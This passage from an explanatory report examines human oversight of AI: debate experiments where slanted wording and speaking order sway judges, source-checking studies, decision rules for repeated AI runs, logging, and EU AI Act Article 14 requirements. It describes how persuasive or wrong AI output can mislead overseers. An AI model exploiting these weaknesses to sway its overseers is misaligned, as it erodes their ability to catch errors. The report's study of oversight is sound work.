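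A judge's verdict can also depend on how well each side presents its case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story they hadn't read. Slanted wording moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but differences in difficulty between the stories could also explain it, because they used only four stories and the correct side always spoke first in two and second in the other two. Showing each debate in both orders would settle the question and would also be a sensible precaution for anyone using debate at work.

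Earlier research on debate was mixed too. Carro and colleagues report that short debates didn't help judges in the first experiments. In later ones, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When the debaters had no such advantage, judges didn't consistently do better with debate than when answering directly. Debate seems most likely to help when the AIs know something the judge doesn't and can point to evidence the judge can assess.

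### Which procedures help overseers?

**Checking sources** has produced some of the most encouraging results. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI had got wrong. The page with each verdict let them open two documents the AI had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

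Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. This 38-point gap is larger than those in the used-car and hiring experiments, and it didn't differ significantly by type of explanation. But every group could open the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the documents contributed. Asking for more research is also easier than overturning a verdict. At the same rates, an overseer of the 80% accurate AI in the opening example would send about 34 of 100 cases for more research, including 13 of its 20 errors. The AI would have been right in the other 21 cases, and researching them would take extra time but wouldn't automatically turn them into mistakes.

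People may check AI advice more when the relevant documents are easy to open. Warren and colleagues found that 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies few people clicked on links to outside sources. People who saw no explanation were the most likely to open everything (83%, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one), so some people may rely on a fluent explanation instead of checking. Focusing on physical evidence may also help. In the detective debates, judges who said they had done this were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the others. This is only a correlation, and careful readers may be more likely to mention evidence.

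**Recording one's own answer first** has mixed support. It prevents overseers from mistaking the AI's view for their own, and Mishra and colleagues cite research in which similar measures reduced over-reliance but required more effort. Yet in the COVID-19 study, where all the judges had recorded an answer, about half of those who were right gave it up when a single adviser argued for a falsehood. Yaniv and colleagues found that already having a view can also make people worse at combining other opinions.

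Recording the overseer's answer is also useful even if it doesn't change anyone's mind. Once the truth is known, an organisation can compare the overseer's answer, the AI's answer and the final decision to see which was most accurate.

**Fixing the number of runs and the decision rule beforehand** stops people from rerunning the AI until it approves, which made approvals almost worthless in the contract example. The support for this procedure here comes from reasoning, not from experiments on overseers. An organisation can also choose a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the same AI approves 90% of sound contracts and 20% of faulty ones, and a contract passes only if three runs all approve it. If the runs are independent, 73% of sound contracts and fewer than 1% of faulty ones pass. When 20 of 100 contracts are faulty, people have to review about 42 of the 100.

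If the AI's answer never changes for half of all contracts, the same rule lets through about 10% of the faulty ones. Reviewers of the remaining contracts also need to be good at telling sound ones from faulty ones, or the rule only shifts mistakes to human review.

The argument for **logging every answer** also rests on reasoning, like the argument for a complete record in the contract example. A useful log should include the exact question, the model version, every answer and the final decision. It won't show whether someone tried the question on a private account first.

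Logs could also help organisations measure oversight quality, but this takes a lot of data. If an overseer overturns 25% of wrong outputs, an organisation needs about 72 wrong outputs to estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points. Collecting that many takes 360 cases if the AI is right 80% of the time and 1,440 if it is right 95% of the time. Someone also has to establish which outputs were wrong. Organisations could mix in test cases with known answers, though this suggestion again rests on reasoning alone. If overseers can recognise the test cases, their performance on them may not reflect their usual work.

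Second opinions and displays of uncertainty often change how much people rely on AI, but in the experiments described earlier they rarely made decisions more accurate.

### What does EU law require?

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to stay alert to what the law calls automation bias, the tendency to follow the output automatically or too readily. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it.

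This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also gives the December 2027 date for listed uses.

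Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the risk of automation bias, but it doesn't set a standard for how many errors they should catch. For remote biometric identification, it also generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Knowing that AI can be wrong may not protect people much from being swayed by it. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants had already seen false, contradictory or invented AI output. They consistently said that the doctor remained responsible for the decision, and one said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. But three described a case in which an AI's output had nearly influenced them strongly.

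Article 14 also names only over-reliance as a bias to watch for. The overseer in the opening example might have overturned 10 correct outputs because they were fully aware of automation bias.
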